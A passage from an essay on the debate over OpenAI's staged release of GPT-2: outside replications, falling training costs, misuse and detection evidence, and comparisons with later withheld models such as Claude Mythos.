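For a little over six months, from 14 February to 22 August 2019, the public had no model as large as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen then published theirs, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Both sides of the dispute over withholding the weights could cite these dates in support.

### Did withholding buy time?

Early in 2019, The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays for and against OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. They differed mainly over the value of a few months' delay. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that refusing to publish could not contain a technology for long, because others would reproduce any discovery within years or even months. He could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release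 date. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He too expected someone to put a working version online within a few months, but he thought the wait was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond and let researchers practise making release decisions with a model whose dangers were limited.

The Brown team thought that many others could have done the same work. "If you gave a high school student guidance, they could probably do it," Gokaslan told WIRED. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, called the work "very easily replicable" in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), and therefore doubted that staged release had been much use in this case. OpenAI could answer that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that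 none had published their replica. Both sides were right on the facts, since a group that can copy a model may not want to release it.

But "easily" was an exaggeration. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, had plenty of computing power, yet his replica turned out much weaker than GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he wrote that Google's research programme gave him more computing power almost whenever he mentioned that he had run out, without a formal application. He also spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money.

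The delay mainly held back people with less money or skill, including most academic researchers as well as small-time spammers. Zelikman conceded that large corporations and governments, which had the most to gain from such a model, could pay for their own. OpenAI used the time to have four universities and institutes study the model, and their results are the best evidence on how dangerous it was.

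### The falling cost of a copy

The Brown team estimated that the computing for its replica cost about $50,000. Karpathy's later projects show how quickly that cost fell. The table lists the smallest GPT-2 separately from the full one because the "$20 GPT-2" in the news has less than a tenth of the full model's parameters.

| Date | What the run produced | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
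| 2019 | Original GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| May 2024 | Smallest GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 8 Nvidia A100 chips | 90 minutes | $20 |
| July 2024 | Full GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | A newer design that matches the full GPT-2's test score | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | The same project with a different dataset | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 2.02 hours | about $48 |

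*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) gives the May 2024 figures, and Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post, gives those for July. The full-size model cost 1/64 as much to train in the July run as it had five years earlier, although Karpathy warned that he had not tested the result comprehensively.

The two runs from 2026 did not reproduce GPT-2 itself. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) set out to match its score on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests on which the original gets 0.2565. His January model has 24 layers instead of GPT-2's 48, uses a newer method of adjusting weights and was trained on web pages that others had filtered for educational value. By his figures, the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 every year, which he credits to better hardware,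 software, algorithms and data together. The March record is in the project's documentation, *nanochat*.

Smaller models have also become cheaper to train. In a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, the best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

These figures show that if a laboratory publishes how its model works and withholds only the weights, the protection weakens every year, even if nobody leaks anything. They are little help in judging whether withholding was useful in the first six months, which depends on how much harm the model could have done in that time.

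### How much danger the largest model added

Two days before the Brown release, OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI reported that this model was roughly as good as the withheld one at writing fake news articles. According to WIRED, Gokaslan and Cohen concluded from that report that their replica would not be significantly more dangerous than what was already public, if it was dangerous at all.

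Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, researchers at Cornell University, showed people news stories written by GPT-2 and real stories from the New York Times. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically selected some to show readers, which OpenAI said was meant to imitate a present-day disinformation operation, where people would also choose what to post. The result therefore applies to a propagandist working with the model. Text posted without human review would probably have been judged credible less often.

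A later Cornell survey compared the sizes. OpenAI published the average credibility scores, out of 10, with the full model in November:

| Model size | Credibility score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

More than three quarters of the improvement in readers' ratings from the 355-million model to the full one had come with the 774-million model, which OpenAI released before the Brown team published anything. OpenAI said the small remaining gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The results also support Gokaslan and Cohen's interpretation, though the pair could not have seen the scores in August and nobody ran the survey on their replica. The survey measured only how readers rated articles, not how cheaply a model could produce text in bulk, which had also worried OpenAI.

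Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied a danger that comes specifically from having the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on text from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the fine-tuned models could produce propaganda for each. But extremists could already fine-tune the smaller public models, and they could not fine-tune the replica on a desktop graphics card. The researchers did not measure how much more the full-size model would help extremists.

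By November, a full-size model had been public for eleven weeks, and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it said it could not know about every threat. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since machine-written spam can look like any other spam, but there was no obvious large-scale misuse.

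### Does release help defenders?

Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools available for identifying fake text generated by the same models.

His argument rests on an experiment in the Grover paper. Zellers and colleagues trained several programs to tell human-written news from articles by Grover, giving them only a limited number of Grover's articles to learn from. A detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detectors built on other models. The paper concluded that publishing strong generators was important for defence.

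OpenAI's later work weakens that conclusion, because it showed that a defender did not necessarily need a copy of the generator. OpenAI based its own detector on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that is not designed to write text, and reported that it recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors based on RoBERTa did better than detectors of similar capacity based on GPT-2, and noted that this partly contradicted the Grover result. RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it, which may make RoBERTa better at assessing a finished text.

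Defenders needed text from the larger models, because OpenAI found that training on it made detectors more accurate and robust. OpenAI had been publishing such text since May. But these samples had limits, because detection depended heavily on the sampling method (the rule for picking among likely next tokens), and fine-tuning a model made its text harder to recognise. Researchers with the weights can try as many variations as they like. The University of Texas could do so with the full model under its agreement with OpenAI, and after 22 August anyone with enough computing power could do so with the replica. Gokaslan and Cohen may have helped defenders at least as much with their dataset, OpenWebText, since Facebook trained RoBERTa partly on it.

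Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector used alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, it catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five out of six flagged posts are then false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI thought a working system might need between 99.9% and 99.99%, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from. Publishing the detector also made it easier to evade, because anyone could rewrite a text until it passed.

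Zhang hoped that making GPT-2 openly available would protect the public without a detector, by teaching people to be sceptical. He argued that society has to restrict technologies such as nuclear weapons, which do physical damage whether or not anyone understands them. Technologies that deceive people, he thought, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. His example was Photoshop, which became available to anyone without destroying trust in pictures, because people learned that pictures could be faked. Zelikman replied that people use pictures mostly to support what they say in words, so there is less to fall back on when the words are suspect. He was most concerned about fake grassroots campaigns, in which a program floods a forum with short comments that seem to come from different people. A reader who knows that such programs exist still can't tell which comments are real,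 and may end up distrusting all of them.

### Should a replicator publish?

Leahy faced the same decision two months before the Brown team and chose not to publish his model. He had first announced, in early June 2019, that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already released a smaller model, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version and was then the largest of its type available to the public.

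Leahy invited people to argue with him. He spoke for an hour with Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and two of the GPT-2 researchers, and came away better informed but not persuaded. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, later convinced him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers would need a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If whoever published first always won, laboratories would cut their safety checks to compete. On 13 June, in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy said that he would keep the model private, though he still stood by most of his original case for release.

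He published a follow-up the same day, *Addendum*, admitting that he had never properly evaluated the model. He had assumed it was as good as GPT-2 because he had similar hardware and had followed the paper closely. The samples he had shown came from a version about halfway through training. Even after learning how weak the model was, he declined to release it, partly because someone might save computing time by building a better model from it, and partly because releasing it would undermine what he had just argued.

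Leahy's decision was therefore mostly a gesture, valuable as an example, because the model he kept private was weak. Gokaslan and Cohen's model worked, but when they published it, OpenAI's largest public model was already half its size, up from less than a quarter in June. Their aim was also different. They wanted to show that people outside the elite laboratories could build such systems, and to let researchers prepare for misuse.

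An example like Leahy's has to persuade almost everyone with a working copy to wait. Suppose six groups have one and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). With twenty groups, it is 88%. When any member of a group can act alone, the least worried member decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse.

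Miles Brundage of OpenAI asked people with similar projects to be cautious and to discuss their release plans with OpenAI first. He acknowledged to WIRED that the Brown work showed how many more people could now build such a model. His request was reasonable, and such a conversation had helped Leahy, but it put OpenAI in the awkward position of advising outsiders on whether to publish copies of its own model. Gokaslan and Cohen had tried to contact OpenAI and got no answer, so their case is a poor test of whether researchers would have listened.

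Others valued the staged release mainly as a precedent. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a useful experiment" that had brought out many details people needed to get right. Huyen thought future projects might now see staged release as an option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, one of the two institutions that built Grover, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark said that AI researchers would one day need many past examples of handling risky work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

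### Clark's second thoughts

Five years later Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. Misuse grew once companies offered simple interfaces that anybody could use, whereas OpenAI had imagined an opponent as skilled as itself. Clark also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its warnings. It had tested synthetic news articles, for example, but not impersonation.

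Clark suspected that the slow release had produced more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He cited Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, as examples. The Brown team's stated aim fits this explanation, but Grover fits it less well because its makers needed a strong generator to study detection. No one can check how many replicas there would have been if OpenAI had published everything in February.

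Clark also doubted that control could have lasted. Starting from a cost of $50,000 in 2019, which he doubled to be careful, he estimated that the same training would cost $250 to $500 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes "more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years. Karpathy's run a month later cost somewhat more than Clark's estimate, but the runs of 2026 were well over a hundred times cheaper than training in 2019. Clark still supported a proposal from the original GPT-2 announcement that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

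### Comparisons with 2025 and 2026

Staged release of weights did not become the norm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts that companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, often as a paid service that kept the weights on the company's computers. OpenAI published no more language-model weights of this kind until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes, about 21 and 117 billion parameters. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model for misuse in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. A partner had done the comparable experiment on GPT-2 after OpenAI had begun releasing the weights.

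In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public on safety grounds, saying it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could repair their systems first. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026) called the decision to withhold it the first of its kind by a major developer since GPT-2. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) compared Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's "early playbook" of promoting a model's dangers while withholding it.

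OpenAI and Anthropic both warned of misuse, shared their models with chosen partners, faced suspicions that they wanted publicity, and moved to a wider release within months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that on 9 June Anthropic opened Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable 5 limits what users can do with it.

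The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. Some specialists were less alarmed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the institute's test had almost no defences, and compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Still, an exploit either works or fails, so this danger is easier to measure than the persuasiveness of an article.

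Delaying Mythos also had a clearer use than delaying GPT-2. When Anthropic made its announcement, 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and each week gave programmers time to fix some. GPT-2 had exposed nothing comparable to repair in 2019. Zhang's argument for openness also does not apply to Mythos, because knowing that hacking exists does not make a computer with a security hole any safer.

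Students could not have repeated the Brown project with Mythos. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design, but Anthropic has not published that of its Claude models, and training a leading model takes far more computing power than a university programme gives away. Rival laboratories were the most likely to match Mythos, since they have their own methods and don't need a published paper. GPT-2's history suggests that the cost of matching Mythos will fall too, but it isn't a reliable guide to how fast, because Mythos is much larger and less has been published about it.

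Releasing Fable 5 also differs from releasing the weights of GPT-2 or its replica. Customers use Fable 5 on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can tighten the safeguards or close an account. Neither OpenAI nor the Brown team could do that once people had downloaded the weights.
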